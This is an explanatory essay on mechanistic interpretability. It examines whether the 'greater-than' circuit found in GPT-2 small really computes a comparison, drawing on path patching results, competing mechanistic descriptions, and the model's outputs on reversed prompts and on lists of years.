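# Does GPT-2's "greater-than" circuit compute greater-than? Evidence from prompts that call for earlier years or no comparison

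## GPT-2 small, the year-span task and the circuit behind it

GPT-2 small is a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. For the input "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", it puts most of the probability on two-digit endings above 32, which would make the war end after it began. The model learned to do this by being trained to predict text, without specific training in comparing years.

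Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, traced the behaviour to a small set of the model's components. Their work belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a trained network's components produce its outputs. They call a part of the network a circuit if it is enough, more or less by itself, to produce some behaviour. They named theirs the greater-than circuit, but they also found it at work on sentences where only an earlier year makes sense, which puts the name in some doubt. "Year-span circuit" is a safer label because it leaves open what the circuit computes. Hanna and colleagues called the mechanism "complex but general" in the abstract for the NeurIPS 2023 conference, but only "complex" in the latest version of the paper.

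### How the model gets from text to a prediction

GPT-2 small reads text as tokens, which are chunks of text from a fixed vocabulary of 50,257. A token may be a whole word, part of a word or a few digits. The model turns each token into a vector (a list of 768 numbers) and passes the vectors through 12 layers. Each layer has 12 attention heads followed by one multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a block of 3,072 simple units called neurons. *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (O'Neill and Bui, 2024) gives these figures in its table of model sizes. In total, the model has 144 heads and 12 MLPs. Layers and heads are numbered from zero, so MLP 11 is the last MLP, and "head 9.1" means head 1 in layer 9.

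A running sum connects these components. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls it the residual stream and explains that every head and every MLP takes its input from the current vector at some position in the text, computes something, and adds the result back to the vector. At any depth, the sum is the original token vector plus everything that earlier components have added. This makes the model easier to take apart, because the final vector splits cleanly into one contribution per component.

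An attention head moves information between positions. It weights each earlier token and copies some of the information there to the current position. An MLP transforms only what is already at its own position. In the war sentence, the model makes its prediction from the vector at the final "17", several tokens after the "32". The MLPs at that final position can't use the 32 until a head has copied information about it there.

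After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector by a table of numbers, the unembedding matrix, to get one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities that add up to one.

### The year-span task

Hanna and colleagues generated their test sentences from the template "The (noun) lasted from the year XXYY to the year XX", where XX is the first two digits of the year and YY is the last two. In the paper's running example, the noun is "war" and YY is 32. The nouns come from a pool of 120 things that can have a duration, such as "abduction" and "work", which the researchers found using FrameNet, a database of word meanings. The published list includes "warfare" but, oddly, not "war".

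The choice of years depends on how GPT-2 splits them into tokens. Its vocabulary gives frequent strings a token of their own. The year 1732 is rare enough to be split into two tokens, "17" and "32", but 1700 is a single token, and so are the years of the twentieth century. In ordinary text, the token "17" is therefore never followed by "00", and a low probability on "00" would reflect tokenization, not arithmetic. Hanna and colleagues left out every single-token year for this reason. They also excluded the lowest and highest remaining year of each century as start years, so that every prompt has at least one right and one wrong answer. That leaves values of YY from 02 to 98, with XX from 11 to 17.

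Any later year is a correct answer, so ordinary accuracy is a poor measure. The authors defined two others. Write $p_y$ for the probability that the model gives to the two-digit year $y$. The first measure is the probability difference:

$$\sum_{y>YY} p_y \;-\; \sum_{y\le YY} p_y$$

It runs from −1, when all the probability is on wrong years, to 1, when all of it is on right ones. Probability that goes to tokens other than two-digit years counts for neither side and so pulls the score towards zero. The second measure is cutoff sharpness:

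$$p_{YY+1} - p_{YY-1}$$

The second measure, cutoff sharpness, compares the probability of the first year after YY with that of the last year before it. It is needed because a model that always answered "99" would get a perfect probability difference without using YY. That model's cutoff sharpness would be zero for nearly every prompt.

Over 10,000 prompts, GPT-2 small averaged a probability difference of 81.7% (standard deviation 19.3 points) and a cutoff sharpness of 6.0% (standard deviation 7.2). The cutoff sharpness is low because the model spreads its probability over a couple of dozen years, so no single year can get much. The model's top guess was a valid year every time, and 98.6% of its top five guesses were valid. With the final "17" cut from the prompt, the model had to supply the century as well, and it still gave about 89% of all its probability to valid continuations.

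The probabilities jump just after YY, stay high for about 15 to 20 years, and then drop. Comparing the two numbers alone would not make 1740 a more likely end than 1790 for a war that began in 1732. Hanna and colleagues suggest that the model learned typical durations from its training text, which seems likely, although they did not check this against the training data.

### Path patching and the 01-dataset

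To find out which components produce this behaviour, Hanna and colleagues used path patching, a method from Wang, Variengien and colleagues' *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), a study of a different circuit in the same model. The idea is to feed one component's contribution along one route from the wrong sentence, leave everything else alone, and see how much the answer suffers. For the route from MLP 10 straight to the output, it goes like this:

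1. Run the model on "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" and record the probability difference.
2. Run it on the same sentence with 1701 in place of 1732, and save what MLP 10 adds to the running sum at the last token.
3. Run the 1732 sentence again. In the final sum that becomes the logits, replace MLP 10's contribution with the saved one. The heads and the MLP of layer 11 still receive MLP 10's normal output.
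4. Compare the new probability difference with the first.

Older methods replace a component's output everywhere at once, so a drop in the score might come from the component itself or from anything downstream of it. Path patching separates these two effects, and it also works for longer routes. To measure what an earlier component contributes through MLP 10, it patches the route through MLP 10 to the output together with the route through MLP 10 and then MLP 11.

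The replacement sentences make up the 01-dataset, which contains every original prompt with YY changed to 01. A component that normally raises the probability of years above 32 will, on the 1701 sentence, raise the probability of years above 01, including 02 to 32, which are wrong for the original prompt. Using 01 therefore makes the test severe, because patching a component both removes its help and makes it favor wrong answers.

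Because the two sentences differ only in YY, the search finds components whose output depends on the start year, but it can easily miss those that determine whether a later year is called for. For example, a component might respond to the words "lasted from the year" by signalling that a later year should follow. Its output could be the same for both sentences, and swapping one output for the other would then change nothing.

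### What the components do

Hanna and colleagues worked backwards from the output, on a smaller set of 490 prompts. They first patched the direct route from each head and each MLP to the logits, one at a time. MLPs 8 to 11 and head 9.1 mattered most. They then traced the inputs to those MLPs. MLP 11 depends mostly on the three MLPs before it, and MLP 10 mostly on MLPs 8 and 9. MLP 9 depends on MLP 8 and head 9.1. MLP 8 depends on six heads: 5.1, 5.5, 6.9, 7.10, 8.8 and 8.11. Several of these heads also affect the output directly, though more weakly than the MLPs, and the circuit includes those connections too.

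That gives seven heads and four MLPs. (The sources don't quite agree on the heads. Some figure captions in the paper have 7.11 and 8.10 where the text has 7.10 and 8.11, and on their conference poster Hanna and colleagues list an eighth head, 6.1. The numbers above follow the paper's text.)

The paper uses the logit lens to show what each component contributes. This method multiplies a component's output by the unembedding matrix, as though the output were the model's final vector. The result shows which next tokens the output pushes up and which it pushes down. The results for every start year can be stacked in a grid, with start years down the side and candidate end years along the top, and the shape of the pattern in the grid shows the component's role.

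The heads' output forms a diagonal line. At the end of the sentence, the heads attend to the YY token and add a spike at YY itself to the running sum. When the sentence has 1732, their output raises "32" more than any other token in the vocabulary. Alone, this would push the model towards "from the year 1732 to the year 1732", which is wrong. The authors interpret the spike as a signal that carries the sentence's year to later MLPs.

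MLPs 9 and 10 show a different pattern. They raise every year to the right of the diagonal, so the raised area forms a triangle. For a start year of 32 it covers 33 to 99, and for 80 it covers only 81 to 99. This triangle is the best reason for calling the circuit "greater-than", but it shows only which years the MLPs raise, not how they compute them. MLP 11 has a similar pattern but raises only roughly the first 50 years after YY. MLP 8 has a diagonal but no triangle.

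A further round of patching separated each MLP's direct effect on the output from its effect through later MLPs, and showed why MLP 8 belongs in the circuit.

| MLP | Fall in performance, direct route patched | Fall in performance, routes through later MLPs patched | Shape under the logit lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 14% | 39% | Diagonal |
| 9 | 28% | 32% | Triangle |
| 10 | 56% | 16% | Triangle |
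| 11 | Not given | No later MLP | About 50 years after YY |

MLP 8 contributes mainly by preparing the input of the other MLPs, while MLP 10 mainly affects the output directly. The model therefore upweights later years over several layers, and even within MLP 10 no single neuron does this alone. Hanna and colleagues say they have no conclusive account of how the MLPs do it. Goodfire's *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism*, which reuses the task, also describes the mechanism as "partially reverse-engineered".

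A known weakness of the logit lens is that it skips the rescaling the model applies to its final vector before unembedding. The authors repeated the analysis of MLP 10's most important neurons with path patching, which includes the rescaling, and got the same shapes at different strengths. So the triangle is probably not an artefact of the lens.

An appendix to the paper traces the heads' information back to the YY token, after MLPs 0 to 3 and heads 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 have processed it. It also shows that in the 01-dataset, where YY is 01, head 7.10 gives rather little attention to that token. Patching therefore does damage both by reducing the heads' attention to the year and by making them carry the wrong year.

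### How much of the behaviour the circuit accounts for

Hanna and colleagues then tested the circuit as a whole. In the sufficiency test, the circuit's connections carried the true prompt, while everything else, which is most of the model, carried the 01 version, which should lead it astray. The probability difference was 72.7%, against 81.7% for the intact model. The paper reports the circuit's recovery, the share of the full score that survives such a test, as 89.5%, although dividing 72.7 by 81.7 gives about 89%. Cutoff sharpness rose from 6% to 8%.

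This first version of the test is somewhat lenient, since the heads receive all their usual input from the early layers. The longer circuit from the appendix, which restricts much of that input, still scored 71.5%, with a cutoff sharpness of 10.5%. However, the signals that determine where its heads attend from the end of the sentence came from the true prompt. The paper also reports results for other circuits of similar size and location. Those with no unbroken chain from the input through the heads and the MLPs to the output did very badly. Among the rest, performance improved with each component shared with the original circuit.

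The necessity test reverses the inputs, so the circuit received the 01 prompt and the rest of the model received the true one. The probability difference fell to −36.6%, meaning that the model gave more probability to wrong years than to right ones. This is expected if the output follows whatever year the circuit receives. A circuit that receives 01 will mostly raise the probability of years in the next couple of decades, which are all too early for a sentence that starts in 1760.

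How far the score falls below zero is less informative. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, ran statistical tests on a simplified version of the circuit. They found that, with 01-style replacements, knocking out the whole model did less damage than knocking out the circuit alone. The amount of damage can hardly measure importance, since the whole model includes the circuit. The anomaly went away when they set the missing inputs to zero instead. They concluded that knock-out scores are not enough to judge a circuit, particularly with 01-style replacements.

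Shi and colleagues' other results are mixed. The circuit reproduced the model's behaviour significantly better than random circuits did, even random ones at 90% of the full model's size, and knocking it out hurt performance more than knocking out random circuits of its own size. So the original paper identified a part of the model that matters for the task. But the circuit failed all three of the stricter tests. A circuit equivalent to the full model should outscore it on about half of the prompts, and this one did so on only 7%. With the circuit knocked out, the remaining model's scores were still statistically related to the full model's, so some relevant information reaches the output by other routes. Finally, around half of the circuit's connections could be deleted without making it less faithful to the model.

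The heads also did well in a test in *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024), which kept all 12 of the model's MLPs but only eight of its 144 heads (the seven from the text and 6.1). The probability difference was 0.768, against 0.817 for the full model, and the model's guess was right 98.9% of the time. The replacement inputs were averages over prompts with impossible end years, unlike Hanna and colleagues', so the 0.768 is not strictly comparable with their 72.7%. The result still suggests that a good part of the original circuit's shortfall comes from the MLPs it leaves out, and that very few heads are needed to get the start year to the end of the sentence.

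## Competing descriptions of the mechanism and what each predicts

On a year-span prompt, the circuit receives a start year and raises the probability of later ones. At least five descriptions fit that behaviour. They differ in which later years the circuit favours and in what it does when the start year or the sentence changes:

- Two-way comparison: the circuit picks a direction from the sentence, later or earlier, and raises the years on that side of YY.
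- Fixed greater-than: the circuit raises every year above YY, in any sentence that makes it active.
- Broad successor: the circuit raises the years soon after YY, perhaps the next decade or two, whatever the sentence calls for. It does nothing for much later years, although they are also greater than YY.
- Exact successor: the circuit raises only YY+1, so 1732 leads to 1733. Some attention heads do work like this, turning Monday into Tuesday, as *Successor Heads* (2023) describes.
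- Late-year preference: the circuit raises high numbers, say 50 to 99, and makes no use of YY.

Several of these mechanisms could be implemented as a lookup table, so the list doesn't include one as a separate mechanism. Such a table would have a row for each start year from 02 to 98 and a column for each end year from 01 to 99, or about 9,600 cells. Filling every cell whose end year is later than its start year gives a fixed greater-than, while filling only the first 16 of those cells in each row gives a broad successor. A network could also produce the same entries from a rule, for instance by keeping the numbers in order along some direction in its vectors and raising the scores of those further along. We couldn't distinguish that rule from a table with the same entries using prompts with two-digit start years.

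The usual test for memorization is to try inputs that were missing from the training text, which is hard here because there are only 97 start years and GPT-2 almost certainly saw all of them. The alternative is to look inside the model. Goodfire trained a second, sparser network to imitate GPT-2 small's MLPs and found that some of its features on this task look like "special-case lookups". One affected the predicted year only when the start year was 11, though the researchers had chosen the features using a single sentence about 1711, which makes features specific to 11 easier to find. Many narrow features like this could add up to either a fixed greater-than or a broad successor, so evidence of lookup doesn't help to choose between them.

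### A worked example with 1732

Suppose the mechanism alone determines the output, all the probability goes to two-digit years, and YY is 32. A fixed greater-than could spread the probability evenly over the 67 years from 33 to 99, and a broad successor could spread it evenly over the 16 years from 33 to 48. An exact successor puts all of it on 33. A late-year preference gives 2% to each year from 50 to 99. A two-way comparison could spread the probability evenly over 33 to 99 on the year-span prompt and over 01 to 31 on a reversed prompt.

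| Description | Probability difference, YY = 32 | Cutoff sharpness, YY = 32 | Probability difference, YY = 74 | Probability difference on a reversed prompt, YY = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-way comparison | 1 | 1.5% | 1 | −1 |
| Fixed greater-than | 1 | 1.5% | 1 | 1 |
| Broad successor | 1 | 6.25% | 1 | 1 |
| Exact successor | 1 | 100% | 1 | 1 |
| Late-year preference | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

With a start year of 32, all five descriptions predict a perfect probability difference on the original task. With a start year of 74, the late-year preference scores zero, because 25 of its 50 years are right and 25 are wrong. Its score is negative for start years above 74 and averages about 0.49 over all start years from 02 to 98. GPT-2 small averaged 0.817, so a late-year preference could be part of the mechanism but can't be all of it.

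The last column keeps the original scoring, in which later years count as positive, so a model that answers a reversed prompt correctly scores −1. Only the two-way comparison does so when the start year is 32. Start years above 74 would make the results harder to interpret, since a preference for late years scores −0.64 at 90 on any prompt because few years are left above 90. A fair test with reversed prompts therefore needs many low start years.

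Cutoff sharpness rules out the exact successor easily, as GPT-2 small averages 6.0% and not something near 100%. It is tempting to go further and match the 6.0% with the broad successor's 6.25%, but that would be a mistake. Under a fixed greater-than, sharpness depends on how many years remain in the century. It is about 1% at a start year of 02, 10% at 89 and 100% at 98, where only 99 is left. The average over the 97 start years is

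$$\frac{1}{97}\left(1+\frac12+\frac13+\dots+\frac1{97}\right)\approx 5.3\%.$$

The broad successor also gets sharper near the end of the century, once its window reaches 99. It averages about 8.7% with a 16-year window and about 7.0% with a 24-year window. GPT-2 small's 6.0% is between the 5.3% and these figures, and the real model also gives some probability to other tokens, so the average can't show which description is right.

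Sharpness at each start year would be more useful. For a fixed greater-than, it rises throughout the range from 02 to 98, while for a 16-year broad successor, it stays flat until 83 and then rises. The distribution of probability over end years is an even more direct test. For a war that began in 1732, a fixed greater-than gives 1772 the same probability as 1733, while the broad successor gives 1772 zero probability.

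By that test, GPT-2 small's output looks like a broad successor, because the probabilities fall off 15 to 20 years after the start year. But under the logit lens, MLPs 9 and 10 look like a fixed greater-than, because they raise every later year. Both could be true, since a fixed greater-than would produce the observed output if something else in the model lowered the probabilities of distant years, such as learned information about how long wars last. MLP 11 may contribute, since it raises only about the first 50 years.

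If the fall-off reflects how long events last, it should come later for a dynasty than for a trip, and it should change in sentences that mention no event. If it comes from a tendency to step forward from the last year mentioned, the noun should make little difference. Hanna and colleagues averaged over randomly drawn nouns, which hides any effect of the noun. Goodfire's researchers leave the noun's influence to future work but presume that nouns for longer-lasting events push the answer later.

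### What interventions can add

Outputs come from the whole model, and the descriptions are about one mechanism inside it. Patching narrows this gap. In the necessity test, the circuit received a sentence with 1701 while the rest of the model received the true start year. If the circuit alone determined the output, the descriptions would predict quite different averages:

- A late-year preference would stay at about 0.49, since it ignores the year.
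- A fixed greater-than would spread its probability over 02 to 99, which averages out to zero across the true start years.
- A 16-year broad successor would put everything on 02 to 17 and average about −0.85.

The actual result was −36.6%, which is strong evidence against a pure late-year preference. Its position between the other two predictions is hard to interpret, because the rest of the model was still active and because Shi and colleagues found the size of knock-out effects to be unreliable with this kind of replacement.

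Reversed prompts also need an intervention before they can settle much, because other components add to the logits along with the circuit. Suppose that without the circuit the model would put 80% of its probability on earlier years and 20% on later ones. If the circuit adds 1 to the logit of every later year, the odds of a later year rise by a factor of about 2.7. Later years then get 40% of the probability, for a probability difference of −0.19. If the circuit adds 3, the factor is about 20, later years get 83%, and the probability difference is 0.67. The circuit raises the logits of later years in both cases, but in the first the model still favors earlier years, which is the correct answer. A negative probability difference would therefore not be enough to establish a two-way comparison. Patching the circuit on a reversed prompt would be a better test, because if the circuit is pushing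 later years, removing its contribution should improve the answers.

If the circuit promotes later years on a reversed prompt, that is strong evidence against a two-way comparison. It isn't conclusive, because the mechanism might be able to work in either direction but use the wrong one for that sentence. To check, a researcher would have to look for any sentence in which the same components promote earlier years. If no such sentence exists, the mechanism always promotes later years, which makes it a fixed greater-than.

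Comparison-free prompts are a weaker test of direction. A random list of years gives a two-way comparison no basis for choosing a direction. If it had no preference, its probability difference for a start year of 32 would still be 0.35, because 67 of the years from 01 to 99 are above 32 and only 32 are not. Averaged over all start years, the score would be about zero. A fixed greater-than or a broad successor would score 1, but so would a two-way comparison that goes forward by default when the sentence gives no direction. These prompts are better for showing how little a sentence needs to contain to activate the circuit.

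Recovery does not distinguish between the five descriptions. High recovery means that the circuit contains the right components, and any of the five mechanisms would produce it if the researchers had found its components. *Position* (2026), a paper on causal claims in mechanistic interpretability, criticizes the field in general for using faithfulness scores, such as recovery, to support causal claims without stating the assumptions those claims need. Its motto is "Validation is not identification". The 89.5% recovery supports the claim that these heads and MLPs account for most of the model's performance on the task, but showing that they compute "greater-than" requires other evidence.

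### The dispute over the name

GPT-2 small favours later years even on prompts that call for earlier ones, and Hanna and colleagues traced this to the same circuit. This is strong evidence against the view that the circuit can compare years in both directions. Whether "greater-than" is still a fair name depends partly on how the circuit works and partly on what one expects of a name.

The defence of the name rests on a distinction between what in a sentence activates the circuit and what the circuit then does to the prediction. Someone who presses plus on a calculator when the problem calls for minus gets the wrong answer, but the calculator has still added. Likewise, a circuit that makes the years 33 to 99 more likely on a reversed prompt has correctly separated the years above 32 from the rest, even though the sentence calls for an earlier year. Hanna and colleagues write in these terms,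 describing the circuit as performing greater-than even on reversed prompts and attributing its activity on random lists to GPT-2's flawed "ability to identify greater-than situations".

On this view, the circuit's fixed direction doesn't count against the name, because greater-than has a fixed direction by definition. A mechanism that could also favour earlier years would be computing less-than as well, and would need a broader name. The name also helps predict mistakes, because if a greater-than circuit is active on a reversed prompt, the wrong answers will be later than YY.

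A critic can answer that the circuit compares nothing, because a comparison takes two numbers and gives an answer that depends on which is larger. The circuit gets one number, the 32, and uses it to raise or lower the scores of possible next tokens. "Carry on forward from the last year" describes this just as well and doesn't suggest that the model has any grasp of size. Years tend to increase over the course of ordinary text, so GPT-2 could have learned the pattern from their order without learning arithmetic.

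The argument about the missing second number seems too strict, because GPT-2 scores all the candidate answers at once and never gets one as a separate input. If the circuit raises a candidate's score exactly when the candidate is above YY, it gives the same answer a comparison would, for every candidate. A fixed greater-than meets this condition, but a broad successor would treat 1790 the same way as 1720 when the start year is 1732. If the circuit turned out to be a broad successor, the calculator defence would fail, because the circuit would be computing something other than greater-than.

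The critic also argues that a name should cover every context in which a component acts. Interpretability researchers have often named a component after its part in one task and later found the name too narrow or too simple. Earlier work on Pythia-160M, another small language model, had labelled one head a "previous-token" head, one that attends to the token just before the current one. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reports that on 150 examples of general text, this head gave the previous token its highest attention score only 42% of the time.

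GPT-2 small has examples too. In the study that introduced path patching, Wang and colleagues called some heads "name movers" because they copied names in the sentences under study. *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (2024) found that each of the five name movers it examined also implements many other relations. Wang and colleagues also found heads that lower the logits of names, which they called negative name movers. *Copy Suppression* (2023) describes those heads more broadly, as lowering the logit of a token that other components are about to copy from earlier in the text.

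These cases are a good reason to test labels on varied text, but they don't transfer directly to the year-span circuit. The Pythia head often did something other than what its label described, whereas the year-span circuit appears to do the same thing on a reversed prompt as before, even though it is unhelpful there. To draw the parallel, a critic would need contexts where the circuit does something other than make later numbers more likely. Hanna and colleagues can't rule out such contexts, because they only tested prompts that share the original task's format and two-digit answers.

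The critic can still reasonably ask what triggers the circuit. Calling its activity on reversed prompts a misfire implies that it should be active on some prompts and not others, and that something in the model distinguishes the two, however imperfectly. The wording of a prompt does affect whether the circuit takes part. Hanna and colleagues found that GPT-2 small relies on entirely different heads and MLPs for the prompt "17YY is smaller than 17", although this prompt, like the war sentence, has a year followed by the first half of another. This is evidence against the circuit being active after every year, in which case it would have no meaningful trigger and its activity on reversed prompts would be normal operation.

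It is unknown what the trigger responds to. The natural place to look would be the heads' queries, the signals at the end of the sentence that help determine where each head attends. Hanna and colleagues noted that the influences on the queries differ from those on the rest of the circuit, but did not pursue those influences. They list as an open question why the circuit is active in the wrong situations.

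### Between memorization and general mathematics

Hanna and colleagues place the circuit somewhere between memorization and generalization. In its simplest form, memorization would mean that GPT-2 had stored a set of acceptable end years for 1732, another for 1733, and so on. Full generalization would mean that it had learned a relation between numbers and could use it wherever a problem required it. On their conference poster, they give three reasons for this intermediate position: the circuit performs greater-than in several contexts, including price ranges and rising lists of years; it has not learned general mathematical knowledge; and it may have memorized the greater-than response.

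The paper has evidence both for and against generalization. When the vectors that enter the late MLPs are reduced to the two directions in which they vary most, the start years fall in order around a curve. The paper cites earlier work in which a toy model trained on modular addition (addition that wraps around, like hours on a clock) developed orderly number representations only once it had moved from overfitting to generalizing. The ordering in GPT-2 would suggest generalization if the circuit depended on it. But removing the directions found in this analysis hardly changed performance, so the circuit doesn't rely on them alone, and the ordering may have little to do with how the MLPs arrive at their answer.

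They also guess at why the model has a greater-than mechanism but apparently no matching one for less-than. Texts that call for a later year are common, so GPT-2 learned to handle them. Texts that call for an earlier year are rarer, and a small model may not have had capacity to spare for them. Limited capacity would also explain why the model reuses one circuit across tasks. This is plausible, but they did not count such texts in the training data. If they are right, a larger model trained on similar text should be more likely to have a mechanism for earlier years.

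"In between" seems a fair summary, but it combines two separate questions. One is whether the circuit gets from 32 to the years above it by stored entries or by a rule, and the other is how widely the model uses the result. The model could use a memorized table in many sentences or a rule in only one. The first of the three reasons is about breadth of use and the third is about stored answers. Neither helps to choose between a fixed greater-than and a broad successor, since either could be memorized or widely used. The second reason does help, because a model with a general mechanism for order should be able to go backwards as well as forwards.

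Hanna and colleagues seem to have become more cautious about generality over time. In the latest abstract, they shortened "complex but general" to "complex", although the conference listing still has the older wording. They don't explain the change, and it may only be a stylistic edit.

The change in what the researchers said about memorization is better evidence that their view shifted. In the introduction to the version with the older abstract, they wrote that the ability was "due not to simple memorization of individual answers" but to a mechanism that generalizes across contexts. By the time of the poster, they thought the circuit might have memorized the greater-than response and described it as generalizing "to some extent". However, at the end of the older version's section on generalization, they had warned that a handful of tasks could not prove that the circuit handles every greater-than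 operation in GPT-2.

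## What GPT-2 small outputs when no later year is called for

The table lists the other tasks that Hanna and colleagues tried. Each keeps the basic form of the year-span prompt, in which one or more numbers lead up to the opening digits of another, but has a different correct answer.

| Prompt | Correct continuation | GPT-2 small's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| "The (noun) started in the year 17YY and ended in the year 17" | Above YY | Above YY |
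| "The price of that (luxury good) ranges from 17YY to 17" | Above YY | Above YY |
| "1599, 1607, 1633, 1679, 17YY, 17" | Above YY, if the list keeps rising | Above YY |
| "The (noun) ended in the year 17YY and started in the year 17" | YY or below | Above YY |
| "The (noun) lasted from the year 7YY BC to the year 7" | Below YY | Above YY, less cleanly |
| Random list of years from one century | None | Mostly above the last year in short lists, evenly split by 20 items |
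| "1799, 1753, 1733, 1701, 16YY, 16" | Below YY | About equally above and below YY |
| "1695, 1697, 1699, 1701, 1703, 17" | 05 | Often 04 |
| "17YY is smaller than 17" | Above YY | YY |

### Prompts that call for a later number

The first three prompts are controls that test whether GPT-2 small gives later years after wording other than "lasted from the year". It does well on all three. Hanna and colleagues report a probability difference of at least 69% on each (another version of the paper has 72%), compared with 81.7% on year-span prompts. If it had failed these controls, its mistakes on reversed prompts might have meant only that it couldn't handle unfamiliar wording.

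The price prompt is the most informative control because it has nothing to do with time. Its 20 nouns include "necklace", "painting" and "fridge", and in the paper both numbers have a dollar sign in front. GPT-2 small still makes the top of the price range higher than the bottom, so the behaviour doesn't depend on events and how long they last. It could still depend on the numbers looking like years, since writers usually put a comma in a price of this size and "1732" has none.

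The rising list contains no words, only four fixed years and a fifth that varies. The sixth year does not have to be later, but after four rises in a row, a later year is the natural guess.

It isn't quite certain which prompt produced one of the published results. An appendix to the paper has a row of three heatmaps showing the probability of each end year for each YY. The text describes the middle one as the result for the price prompt, but the caption gives a different sentence, "The (noun) happened in 17YY. Some years later, it is now the year 17". The text also reports that the model does worse on this middle task, with a probability difference of 75% rather than 90%, but that figure could belong to either sentence. A later number is correct in both, so the prompt is a valid control either way. If the caption is right, though, the paper has no heatmap for prices, and the evidence that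 the behaviour extends beyond dates is weaker than it looks.

### Prompts that call for an earlier number

"The war ended in the year 1732 and started in the year 17" should continue with 32 or a lower number, but GPT-2 small predicts years above 32. This prompt differs from the first control only in that "started" and "ended" are swapped, which makes the pair the cleanest comparison in the paper. The swap reverses the correct direction, yet the model predicts later years for both prompts.

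It is unclear how strongly GPT-2 small favours later years on the reversed prompt, because Hanna and colleagues give a heatmap but no probability difference. Their commentary is also easy to misread. Under the heading "Tasks Completed Incorrectly", they write that both reversed tasks "are completed successfully", which must mean that the later-year pattern shows up clearly. Their poster also lists the reversed prompts with the price prompt and the rising list as behaviours that the circuit supports, grouping them by mechanism rather than by whether the answers are right.

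A score would matter here because the description "predicts numbers greater than YY" could fit very different results. If the probability difference were 90% on the control and 88% with the verbs swapped, the order of the verbs would have almost no effect on GPT-2 small's output. If it were 30% with the verbs swapped, the swap would have a large effect, though not enough to reverse the answer. The second result would give much stronger support to the view that the model has some grasp of direction.

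The mistake may be partly reasonable, because writers usually tell events in the order they happened. A text that mentions an ending and then a start may therefore describe two separate episodes, such as strikes that ended in 1732 and started again in 1740. This reading is fairly natural for "raids", "strikes" and "patrols", which are all in the noun pool, but it works badly for "dynasty" or "voyage". The prompt also has no "again", so this probably explains only a small part of the result. A breakdown by noun would help to check, as would a sentence like "The war that ended in the year 1732 had started in the year 17", which rules out a second start.

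The BC prompt also calls for a lower number. Years BC count down, so a war that began in 732 BC and ended later in the same century has an end year below 732. GPT-2 small again predicts higher numbers, but less clearly. Perhaps "BC" lowers the predictions a little.

Tokenization could also be the cause. Hanna and colleagues excluded single-token years from the main task, but they don't describe doing the same for the BC prompt, and GPT-2's vocabulary has single tokens for many three-digit numbers. If 740 is normally one token, as 1700 is, the probabilities for two-digit endings after "7" may not mean much.

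Another problem with the BC prompt is that a higher number isn't always wrong. The era comes after the year, so the second year could be AD. A tradition might last from 732 BC to 750 AD, though a trip could not. The evidence that GPT-2 small gives later years where earlier ones are required therefore comes mostly from the "ended and started" sentence.

### Random lists of years

The comparison-free test is in hannamw's *gpt2-greater-than*, the paper's code release, among a few small notebooks that correspond to discussions with reviewers. It prompts GPT-2 small with random sequences of years from the same century and measures the share of predictions that fall below the last year in the list. That share would average 50% for a model with no preference for earlier or later years.

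When the list is short, most of the years GPT-2 small predicts are later than the last one in the list. The share that are earlier rises smoothly as the list gets longer and reaches 50% by 20 items.

GPT-2 small may simply output a year later than the last one it was given, regardless of context. It could also have learned a sensible default. Lists of years in ordinary text mostly run forwards, so a model trained to predict text should favour a later year until the list gives evidence against it.

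GPT-2 also tends to keep other kinds of list in order. *How much do language models copy from their training data?* (2021) gives several examples. In one, GPT-2 numbered a series of paragraphs from "Firstly" to "Fourteenthly", and the last two words were novel. In another, it continued an alphabetical list of companies mostly in alphabetical order. But these lists were already in order, so both readings predict that GPT-2 would continue the order.

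The effect of list length is evidence against the first reading in its pure form, because a habit that did not depend on context at all would give the same result for three items as for 20. It is also evidence against a late-year preference, which would keep about 75% of predictions above the last year regardless of the list's length.

The sensible expectation has a difficulty too, because random lists stop looking sorted almost at once. Only one in 120 lists of five different years is in ascending order by chance. Imagine a reader who expects a later year until the first fall, and from then on treats every year in the century as equally likely. For random lists of $n$ years, the average share of this reader's guesses that fall below the last year is

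$$\frac12-\frac{1}{n!}\cdot\frac{n}{n+1}.$$

Here $1/n!$ is the chance that the list is still in order, and $n/(n+1)$ is the average share of the century that lies below the last year of an ordered list. The formula gives 17% for two years, 38% for three, 47% for four and 49% for five. If GPT-2 small's rise is spread over most of the range up to 20 items, it is far slower than the formula's.

A more patient reader would treat order as a matter of degree. Suppose this reader starts out 90% sure that the next year will be later, gives that expectation the weight of five observed steps, and counts each rise or fall in the list as one more step. On random lists, this reader would give an earlier year an average chance of 17% after two items, 28% after five and 42% after 20. The climb is smooth, though it doesn't quite reach 50%. So the smoothness doesn't rule out a sensible expectation, but it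 does suggest one that responds slowly to evidence.

The habit could still explain this result. GPT-2 small might always push toward years after the last one, while another part of the model repeats years from earlier in the list and gains influence as the list grows. Because the years are random, the repeated ones would be earlier than the last year half of the time, so a constant push would look like a fading expectation. Random lists can't separate these two explanations, because longer ones also tend to contain more falls.

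### Falling lists and lists with a fixed step

The falling list, "1799, 1753, 1733, 1701, 16YY, 16", is a better test of whether list length alone explains the predictions. It has as many years as the rising control, but each year is earlier than the one before. GPT-2 small predicts later years on the rising list and spreads its probability roughly symmetrically around YY on the falling one. If only length mattered, the two results should be similar, so the predictions must depend somehow on the years earlier in the list, most likely on their order.

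The model also reaches an even split after only five years on the falling list, but takes up to 20 items on random lists. An expectation that weakens with each fall would produce this pattern, and the patient reader reaches exactly 50% after four falls in a row. This comparison is suggestive at best, because it uses only one rising list and one falling list, and the first four years of each never change. Still, on lists of years, the sensible expectation fits the results better than a blind habit does.

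It is only partly sensible, though, because the obvious prediction after four falls in a row is a fifth. GPT-2 small stops favouring later years but doesn't start favouring earlier ones. Longer falling lists would show whether it ever does. An even split after 20 falls would suggest that context can switch the forward tendency off but can't reverse it, which would be evidence against a two-way comparison.

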